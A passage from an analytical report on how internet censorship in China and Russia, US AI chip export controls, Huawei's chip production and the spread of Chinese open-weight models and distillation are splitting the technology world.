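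Chen and Yang concluded from this pattern that students had underestimated the value of foreign news. The newsletters had not worked, so the main obstacle was not ignorance that foreign news existed. It was probably not fear either, since a few dollars would hardly have overcome it. Students who started reading came to trust the Chinese government less and were 64 percent more likely to plan graduate study abroad, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* They passed on only some of what they learned. When a student knew about a censored event from foreign news, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

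Elite students in Beijing are not typical of China, and about a quarter of the participants dropped out before the final survey. Still, the results explain how censorship can work even when people can get around it. In *Breaching the Great Firewall* (American Economic Association, 2019), Yang, who grew up in China, attributes the low demand for uncensored information partly to a generation that has known only the filtered internet.

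Demand for foreign tools was stronger than demand for foreign news. Active users who received no encouragement spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, more than half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. People use an AI model more like a search engine than a newspaper, so the indifference to foreign news may be a poor predictor of how they would react to losing a foreign model.

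### Russia's sovereign internet

Russia started later than China. When the state began to censor websites in 2012–2014, more than half of Russians already used the internet, according to Re: Russia (2025). In 2018, the state tried to block the messaging app Telegram and publicly failed. Telegram kept moving to new addresses on American cloud services, and the regulator, Roskomnadzor, blocked millions of these addresses, which disrupted unrelated websites.

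In 2019 Russia passed its Sovereign Internet Law, officially to protect the country from cyberattacks, according to *Circumventing the Sovereignization of the Russian Internet*. The law required internet providers to install state filtering equipment, known by its Russian initials, TSPU, though most users noticed little at first. The equipment examines the traffic itself, so it does not rely only on lists of addresses. A control centre in Moscow connected to it can slow a single platform or cut off a whole region, according to CEPA's *Putin Wakes Up to the Danger of a Free Internet*.

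Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter within weeks of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2025 it interfered with calls on WhatsApp and Telegram and stopped new users from registering with Russian phone numbers. In March 2026 it began large-scale disruption of Telegram, which had over 95 million users in Russia (Domańska and Wiśniewska, 2026, *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns*). By mid-2026 it had blocked WhatsApp altogether.

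The state's replacement is Max, a messaging app that the Russian company VK launched in spring 2025. Every smartphone sold in Russia must come with it, and some government services work through it. In August 2026 the four main mobile operators stopped charging for the data it uses. By then Max had nearly 70 million daily users and had overtaken Telegram, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026).

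Those figures show that a state can move people to a new app, but not that they trust it. Some Russians keep Max on a second phone because they fear surveillance, which VK denies. The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026) reports that even loyal officials do this, and that some remove the microphone and camera from that phone.

### Shutdowns and white lists

Since spring 2025 the FSB, Russia's security service, has also ordered operators to switch off mobile internet across whole regions, sometimes for days. It says Ukrainian drones use mobile networks to navigate. The shutdowns stopped Russian services as well as foreign ones, so in autumn 2025 the government introduced "white lists" of sites that must keep working. The lists include government portals, payment systems, online shops and pro-government media.

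New Eastern Europe (2025) compares Russia's white list to the beginnings of China's Great Firewall. However, the firewall allows foreign sites by default, whereas phones can reach only the sites on the white list during a Russian shutdown.

A white list is difficult to enforce because unrelated websites often share one IP address. If an operator lets through an approved online shop, it may also let through a VPN provider at the same address. Some owners also get an ordinary site approved and then change what it offers. Meduza's *Russia's Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Russia's Digital Development Ministry therefore told hosting companies to move approved sites into separate ranges of addresses. The FSB had already approved the plan, and white lists were in use in 77 regions, according to The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам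 велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026).

By November the white list held more than 900 services, and the minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that operators were close to the technical limit for expanding it, according to Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026). A country's economy depends on far more than 900 websites and the connections between them.

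Mueller's objection still holds in a narrow sense, because the approved sites run on the same protocols as every other site. But a phone limited to the white list cannot reach most of the internet. Under Drake and colleagues' definition, a shutdown has a governmental cause but an effect close to technical fragmentation.

In October 2026 the ministry was discussing whether to go further and send all foreign traffic through the TSPU filters, a step that Meduza's *Russia still hasn’t found an effective way to curb VPNs* describes as effectively a technical separation from the global internet. It also proposed limiting each user's foreign traffic, according to The Moscow Times' *Власти задумали ограничить зарубежный интернет-трафик для россиян* (2026). These measures would inspect and ration the connection to the rest of the world but would still not replace IP. Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade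 trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026) puts the planned budget for traffic filtering at a record 60 billion roubles over three years.

### What users and businesses pay

In the first half of 2026, customers of the Russian operator Sbermobile used over 40 percent less mobile data than a year earlier in the Voronezh, Ivanovo, Kursk and Krasnodar regions, and 30 percent less in Moscow, according to CNews' *Россияне массово отказываются от мобильного интернета* (2026). One operator's customers may not represent the country, but the fall coincided with the shutdowns, which left Moscow without normal mobile internet for almost three weeks in March.

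The white lists left out some essential services. In late July, CNews found that during a shutdown, none of the four largest operators let customers reach Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, which has more than 100 million clients. The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’* (2026) reports that some people went back to cash and paper maps.

The campaign against VPNs has hurt Russian companies too. In March 2026 Russians downloaded the five most popular VPN apps 9.2 million times from Google's app store, 14 times as often as a year before. In April, on the regulator's instructions, banks and large online shops began turning away visitors using a VPN. Some shoppers kept their VPNs on and stayed away, and traffic to Wildberries, Russia's equivalent of Amazon, fell by 10 percent at the same time.

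The disruption has continued, with the VPN provider Amnezia counting 80 incidents in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October, according to Pedler (2026), in *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown*. Amnezia has an interest in publicising the restrictions because it sells a way around them, but the state's own statements confirm the general picture. President Putin told lawmakers in April that relying only on bans was "counterproductive". His approval rating in a state poll had fallen from 75.1 percent in February to 65.6 percent in April, though rising prices, taxes and the war also contributed.

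### Early and late separation

Much of the difference between the two countries comes from timing. Only about 6 percent of Chinese people were online when the Great Firewall began operating in 2003. Most of those who came online later never had a Facebook or YouTube account to lose, and their friends and customers were already on Chinese services. Russians relied on WhatsApp and Telegram daily before the state acted against them, and each person who left lost touch with others who stayed.

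China and Russia also differed in the quality of their substitutes for foreign services. WeChat was already dominant when China blocked WhatsApp, while Max was only months old when Russia began restricting its rivals. Russia had strong domestic companies in some markets, such as search and online shopping, so users there had much less reason to miss the foreign ones. The worst damage in those markets came from internet shutdowns and VPN rules that harmed the Russian companies.

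Blocking access to foreign AI models harms users least where domestic models are nearly as good, so Chinese users lose less from such a barrier than Europeans would. Europeans rely on American models much as Russians relied on WhatsApp. Without those models, they would have to use weaker local ones or open-weight models from China.

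## American chip controls and China's own AI chips

Since October 2022, American export controls have stopped companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips and many of the machines that make them. China now produces its own AI chips, but they are weaker than American ones and far fewer in number. Since 2025, the Chinese government has also refused some chips that the United States was willing to sell.

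### Why a few governments can withhold AI chips

A finished AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon called dies. Logic dies do the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside them and feed them data through thousands of tiny wires. TSMC makes nearly all the logic dies, using ASML's machines. According to Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, only three companies supply Nvidia with HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

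All these companies are in the United States or in places that depend on it for their security, so a few governments control these chokepoints. CoCom had to coordinate more members and monitor a much longer list of goods.

### The controls of 2022 to 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes the American chip controls. In October 2022 it banned the sale to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. The aim was to hinder China from training or running AI models at scale, as McGuire explains in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. McGuire worked on technology at the State Department and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

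Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip for the Chinese market that complied with the limits. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek used H800s for V3 and R1, the models that made it famous. BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had less than a sixth of the processing power of its H200.

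American rules also bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies. But TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2023 and 2024, according to McGuire. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought them through Sophgo, a company that acted as a front.

In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added high-bandwidth memory to its export controls. Chinese companies had expected the rule and bought about 13 million stacks of the memory in the last months of that year. China responded within a day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which electronics makers need.

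### The reversals of 2025

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days. The rule would have sorted all countries into tiers with different licensing requirements for chips. It also covered the weights of some AI models. After protests from companies and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, which left exporters unsure which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

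The Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The halt left Nvidia with unsold stock that cost it billions of dollars. When the United States lifted the halt, the Chinese government refused to let the chips in. McGuire called this "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain something better.

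China also had exports it could restrict. It refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, and in April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into the strong magnets in electric cars and missiles. In October it announced controls on five more rare earths and on some processing equipment and battery materials. These controls also applied to foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States controls foreign chips made with American technology, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

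China suspended the October controls for a year after trade talks with the United States. In November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027. It has separately suspended restrictions on selling critical minerals to the United States until 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). China still requires licences for the first seven rare earths. The short extensions let it bring back the suspended controls quickly if the United States tightens its chip controls.

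### The H200, which both governments restricted

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, the most powerful AI chip the United States had approved for export there. Nvidia had to send the chips through the United States so the government could collect a 25 percent tariff on them.

Under a policy of January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would now consider export licences for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory that moves less than 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Forkast. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H200 has a similar processor and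 faster memory. Nvidia's newer B300 exceeded both limits, with a TPP of about 54,000 and memory that moves 8,000 gigabytes per second. Exporters also had to meet six conditions, including independent laboratory tests and caps on shipments.

Few H200s reached China at first. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports". American paperwork was one obstacle, and The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had been pressing his staff to approve sales faster. The Chinese government was another obstacle, because it was refusing most deliveries. In Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University,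 says that the Chinese government would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

In August China allowed the first H200s to reach ByteDance and Tencent, two of its largest internet companies, under case-by-case import licences. The United States had approved up to 100,000 chips for each buyer, but China required most of them to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*).

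### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

Until late 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy a chip could usually rent it abroad. Megaspeed, for example, filled data centres in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware and sold computing time to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

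A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents "significant" computing power. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between them. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

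The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the user is headquartered in the United States. It makes TSMC harder for Chinese chip designers to use, and it formally ends most of the Diffusion Rule.

Officials disagreed over how strict the policy should be. BIS (2026) unusually announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. McGuire told the *Wall Street Journal* that this showed the Commerce Department had resisted it "to the bitter end". The bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue in 2027. If that is roughly right, Chinese customers were getting far more Nvidia computing power through foreign data centres than through licensed H200 sales.

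### Huawei's chips and SMIC's factories

Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips. Its main product in 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions because fast memory, known as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), is scarce. To answer a question, a model first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then generates the answer piece by piece, which takes fast memory because the model's weights must be read again for each piece. Huawei sells the 950PR, which uses slower but less scarce memory, for the first stage and saves its HBM for the 950DT, which suits the second.

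Huawei's Ascend 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which is four years older, when calculating with eight-bit numbers. But Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200. These assessments differ partly because the Ascend can also calculate with four-bit numbers, which the older Nvidia chips do not support directly. It is twice as fast with four-bit numbers, matching the H100's eight-bit speed. Four-bit numbers are less precise, so this comparison overstates the Ascend's performance on work that needs eight bits.

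SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, now makes most of Huawei's logic dies. It lacks ASML's most advanced lithography machines, so it prints fine patterns in several passes with older ones, which is slow and expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's newest chips use. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030, because Chinese replacements for the advanced machines are unlikely before then.

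Defects also limit the size of SMIC's dies, since one flaw can ruin a die. In an example from Epoch AI, a defect rate that leaves 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips working would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre AI dies working. This probably explains why Huawei reduced its logic dies from about 665 square millimetres in the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, to about 400 in the 950.

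Huawei's long-term plan is to stack logic dies so that two layers of older transistors match one layer of newer ones. The company began with a phone chip in 2026 and plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030. American controls do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers. The Dutch company Besi, which makes some of these machines, earned 45 percent of its revenue in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from 27 percent in the first half of the year. Nvidia expects to stack its own, denser dies in 2028.

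### Memory and total output

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the most immediate limit on Huawei's AI chip production. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and calculated that Huawei would need at most 20,000 of them to get millions of Ascend dies a month. China's main memory maker, CXMT, only began to expand its HBM production in 2026.

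Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips by working out how many each source of memory could supply. Half are 950PRs with the slower memory. Another 430,000 are older 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, and 80,000 are 950DTs with smuggled HBM. That leaves 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. The smuggling figures are highly speculative, since Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors.

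| Epoch AI's estimates | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chip compared | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Trillions of four-bit operations per second | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 4 | 8 |
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of 2026 chips, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

By these estimates, Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but those chips provide less than 4 percent as much computing power. The upper end of Epoch AI's range is 6 percent. These figures cover only the two companies, so they leave out smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon, which shipped about 142,000 chips in 2025, and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

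Estimates of Huawei's output have risen. In December 2025, McGuire's median assumption was 400,000 chips for 2025 and a million for 2026. He considered 800,000 and two million very aggressive. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000 for 2025 and about 1.5 million for 2026. McGuire underestimated how many chips Huawei could make, but his conclusion about total computing power still holds because Nvidia's newer chips are so much faster.

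The foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also running out. Epoch AI expects that without it, Huawei's output will stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 Ascend chips, whereas Nvidia's standard rack holds 72. But the Huawei system draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia hardware. A larger system with 8,192 chips was due in late 2026. Data in a system of that size must pass through several shared connections, so the system's speed depends heavily on how well the software divides the work.

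### Replacing CUDA

Programmers control Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a collection of software tools that Nvidia has developed for nearly two decades. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips.

CUDA is hard to replace because it improves with use. The leading AI companies push Nvidia's hardware to its limits, report problems, and benefit from the fixes. Huawei needs such customers to improve CANN, and the shortage of Nvidia chips is sending them to Huawei. Huawei has published much of CANN's code and made it work with PyTorch, the tool that most AI researchers use. It also gave the Ascend 950 hardware support for CUDA's style of programming, so that developers have less to relearn. The AI Track's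 *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market* counts more than four million CANN developers, though that figure does not show how many do serious work with it.

Other Chinese chips have their own software and number formats. Laboratories can run separate jobs on different brands of chip, but there is little public evidence that anyone has trained one large model on several brands at once.

### Models trained or served on Chinese chips

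Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimate that Nvidia's GB300 is about three times as fast as an Ascend 950DT at running a trained model for users. They estimate that the advantage grows to eight to ten times in frontier training, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly and one slow machine delays the rest.

DeepSeek's founder told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, according to a leaked transcript. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate that such a fleet could plausibly handle DeepSeek's current traffic. It could also do much of the post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour. A group that includes Huawei has post-trained V4-Pro, a version of DeepSeek's April 2026 model V4, on at least 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, according to Tom's Hardware's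 *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. But nothing public shows that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from trillions of words.

The best evidence of pre-training on Chinese chips comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company. In June 2026 it disclosed that it had trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on about 50,000 Chinese chips. Meituan did not name the maker, but it wrote that the chips had less memory than an H800, which rules out the Ascend 910C that many observers had assumed it used. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think the older Ascend 910B or something similar is more likely.

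Meituan needed three years to get there. Its engineers began adapting their software in July 2023 and met with the chip supplier every week. Tech Buzz China (2026), in *The Month China Closed the AI Stack*, describes some of the problems they faced. When the team first connected 10,000 chips, the program that assigns work to them crashed because the amount of memory the job needed was too large a number for the program to represent. Bits in memory flipped at random, which is rare on one chip but routine across tens of thousands. One operation ran 20 to 70 times slower than normal until the team redesigned it.

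LongCat-2.0's training run was large but not at the frontier. The model uses only about 48 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or fragment of a word), and it trained on 35 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 10²⁵ operations. In independent tests, the model performed about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models.

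Other Chinese developers report training models on domestic chips. Huawei trained its 718-billion-parameter Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips, and Baidu reportedly trained a version of ERNIE 5.1 on chips from its subsidiary. Z.ai trained an image model, GLM-Image, on Ascends, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* (2026). Z.ai's much larger language model, GLM-5, was also trained on Ascends, according to a Reuters report cited in Hugging Face's *GLM-5*.

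China's strongest models seem to depend on Nvidia chips for training, the hardest stage. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy. Some of that training may have taken place in foreign data centres. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs could complete a training run the size of Kimi K3's in about 49 days, compared with five days for the same number of Nvidia GB300s. A laboratory can wait 49 days for one run, but slower experiments beforehand would be a greater difficulty, because the final run may use only a fifth or less of the computing needed to develop a new model.

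### The dispute over whether the controls work

McGuire and other supporters of the controls point to China's chip shortage. DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint. In late 2025 American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, a difference McGuire attributes mainly to the lack of chips. Chinese developers also rented Nvidia hardware abroad, which suggests that Chinese chips were not good enough.

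Opponents argue that the controls gave Huawei a market it could not have won otherwise. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, called conceding China "a disservice to our country". Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China. Huawei now expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Morgan Stanley forecasts that Chinese suppliers will meet 86 percent of the country's demand by 2030. Jin and colleagues report that Chinese research shifted towards methods that need less computing power after the 2022 controls, but they do not claim that the controls caused the shift.

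Huawei's revenue and market share are weaker evidence than they look, because a supplier can dominate a market that has far too few chips. They also don't show whether American controls or the Chinese government protected Huawei from competition. McGuire believed that the Chinese government had blocked the H20 only to bargain for a better chip, but it also refused most deliveries of the better H200 for months, and then kept most of the approved chips off the mainland. This suggests that it wanted to protect Chinese suppliers anyway, so lifting the American controls might not have restored Nvidia's sales.

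Supporters and opponents of the controls can both be right, since their arguments mostly concern different periods. For 2026 the evidence favours the supporters, because China has much less computing power than it would buy if both governments allowed it. The opponents are concerned with the 2030s, when Huawei, SMIC and CXMT could make competitive chips thanks to the customers and money they are gaining now. If China also learned to make advanced lithography machines, the United States would lose its main chokepoint, and Caixin Global expects that the split in hardware would then deepen.

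If Huawei's production falls in 2027, with the foreign memory gone, that would show that the controls still limit what Huawei can make. If Huawei instead used Chinese memory to make many more chips than Epoch AI expects, that would support the view that protected demand is building an industry. Sales outside China would be stronger evidence for that view, because foreign customers can choose Nvidia.

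The rental rule offers another test. If Chinese laboratories lose their foreign data centres in February 2027 and their next models fall further behind, then Nvidia's chips had contributed more to their models than Chinese chips had. If the gap stays the same, the result will be harder to interpret, because Chinese hardware might have become good enough, or the laboratories might have found other ways to rent chips or copied more from American models.

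## Chinese open-weight models and the copying of American ones

Chinese laboratories that are short of chips can save computing power by learning from existing models, and many train on the answers of American ones. Most publish their own models for anyone to download, and American companies build on them, so capability spreads between the two countries in both directions.

### Why published models spread

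Developers who publish a model's weights usually upload them to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Deleting the page later does not remove the copies that other people have made, so a government that forbids its companies to publish new models still cannot withdraw the ones already released.

Published models also improve after release because outsiders can fine-tune them (train them further for a particular task). Jin and colleagues compared 189 official Chinese and American releases with 1,792 models that others had made from them. In every size class, the best derived models repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests. The gains were largest for small models.

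Small models also spread most easily because they can run on an ordinary laptop. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of downloads and those with more than 100 billion for 1 percent, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*.

### How distillation works

A developer distils a stronger model, called the teacher, by collecting its answers to many questions, discarding the poor ones, and training a second model, the student, to give a high probability to answers like the teacher's. A company that owns both models can also train the student on the probability the teacher assigned to every alternative word. An outside customer generally sees only the words the teacher produced, which are less informative but still useful for training.

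Training a Chinese model on an American model's answers can take only a small number of examples. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Reuters found this project and many others in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In another project, Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for small Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query.

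Distillation transfers selected skills, such as solving a type of mathematics problem or planning a programming task. It does not reproduce everything the teacher model can do, because the student model learns mainly from the questions the teacher was asked. The student must also be capable enough to learn from the answers. The Shanghai team started with a 72-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already trained, so distillation reduced the need for computing power but did not remove it.

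The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Espionage similarly displaced original work in East German industry.

### Whether the chip controls made China more open

American restrictions may have pushed Chinese developers to publish their models, or the developers might have done so anyway. Jin and colleagues looked for evidence in Chinese policy documents, releases of open models, activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, scientific papers, their authors' company ties, and American patents.

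Their main test used GitHub "forks", the copies programmers make of a project so they can change it. They counted weekly forks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip-making, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. For each event they compared Chinese with American activity, and projects related to large language models (LLMs) with other projects.

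After these events, forks of LLM projects in the Chinese group rose by an average of 0.143 per project per week, or about one extra fork a week for every seven projects. In the American group, they rose by 0.012 per project per week. The two groups diverged most around the export controls that directly limited access to chips.

But Jin and colleagues did not know where the programmers were, so they assigned forks to China or the United States by time of day, counting everything up to the hour beginning at 17:00 as Chinese. GitHub's public records use Universal Time, and if the study did too, its Chinese group includes Europe's working day and much of the American morning. A surge of forks from Europe or India would then look like a Chinese response to American policy.

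Other events also make it hard to establish a cause. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, the same month as the last set of controls, and the release gave programmers a separate reason to copy LLM projects. The Chinese government supported open technology before the controls began, and its "Internet Plus" strategy encouraged open and collaborative innovation in 2015. Chinese companies also had a commercial reason to give models away, because doing so helped them win users from better-known rivals.

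The study's evidence that Chinese research shifted towards saving computing power has a similar weakness, because it compares the number of papers each country published on the subject, not their share of that country's output. China's AI research was growing quickly overall, so the gap could have widened even if Chinese researchers had not changed their priorities.

Jin and colleagues claim only that containment is "associated with" a more open Chinese ecosystem. Their results fit the idea that restrictions made open models more attractive in China, but do not show how many models Chinese companies would have published without the restrictions.

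### Who uses DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi

Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models on Hugging Face from November 2023. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million, almost twice as many as Meta's Llama, while DeepSeek and Kimi had far fewer.

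Other counts are higher because they cover more models or more websites. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) gives Hugging Face's figures for 2026 up to August: about 2.045 billion downloads for Qwen, 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba's total of more than 3 billion also includes downloads from other platforms, such as China's ModelScope.

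Downloads are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including those from automated software tests. A company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers with it adds only one download. Much of Qwen's lead comes from small models that suit tests and experiments. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi), MiniMax and Z.ai combined. When Lambert and Brand compared large models only with others of similar size, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super did exceptionally well, and DeepSeek V3.2 did worse than expected.

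The number of derivatives, the models that people build from a base model, is better evidence because fine-tuning takes some effort. By February 2026, 69 percent of new derivatives in Lambert and Brand's data came from Qwen. *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (凤凰网, 2026) reports more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives in total, while Alibaba claims over 300,000 (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). The difference may come from repackaged copies, which Lambert and Brand leave out of their count.

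OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, records actual use. In January 2026, Chinese models handled 72.7 percent of the text that its leading open models processed, and DeepSeek had the largest share of any developer. By July, the six most popular models on the service, open or closed, were all Chinese (龙, *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*). These shares probably overstate China's position in the whole market, because OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and large companies often buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

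Price is the main attraction of Chinese models for companies outside China. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 solved 69 percent of the tasks at an average cost of $3.99, while Claude Fable 5 solved 70 percent at $13.41, according to 凤凰网. Analysts at the bank UBS found in June 2026 that about 60 percent of companies had limited their AI spending. Many now use the most expensive models only for difficult work and cheaper ones, some of them Chinese, for simple tasks.

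Prominent American developers also build products on Chinese models, as Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. 华尔街见闻 reports that most American open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Some are only conversions that let a Chinese model run well on a particular chip. AMD publishes many of these conversions to show off its hardware.

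Jin and colleagues found that American patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but hardly ever Qwen or DeepSeek, although researchers at American companies discuss the Chinese models in their papers. They suspect that companies avoid naming Chinese technology in legal documents. The United States normally publishes a patent application 18 months after filing, which could explain part of the pattern. It can't explain all of it, because the first Qwen models date from 2023.

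### The American answer

On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for programming and office work. Hindustan Times' *Amazon unveils its own open-weight AI model Ergo, faster chip* (2026) presents it as a rival to both Chinese models and closed American ones. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Ergo and several other models completed in four of the tests in Amazon's announcement (2026). Amazon keeps the tasks in the first test private.

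| Model | Weights | Amazon's software test | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 85.3 | 71.3 | 65.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 80.8 | 71.2 | 58.3 | 67.9 |
| Amazon Ergo | open | 65.4 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 21.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | 58.6 | 77.9 | 63.3 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 55.3 | 69.2 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | open | 44.3 | 69.5 | 36.9 | 5.7 |

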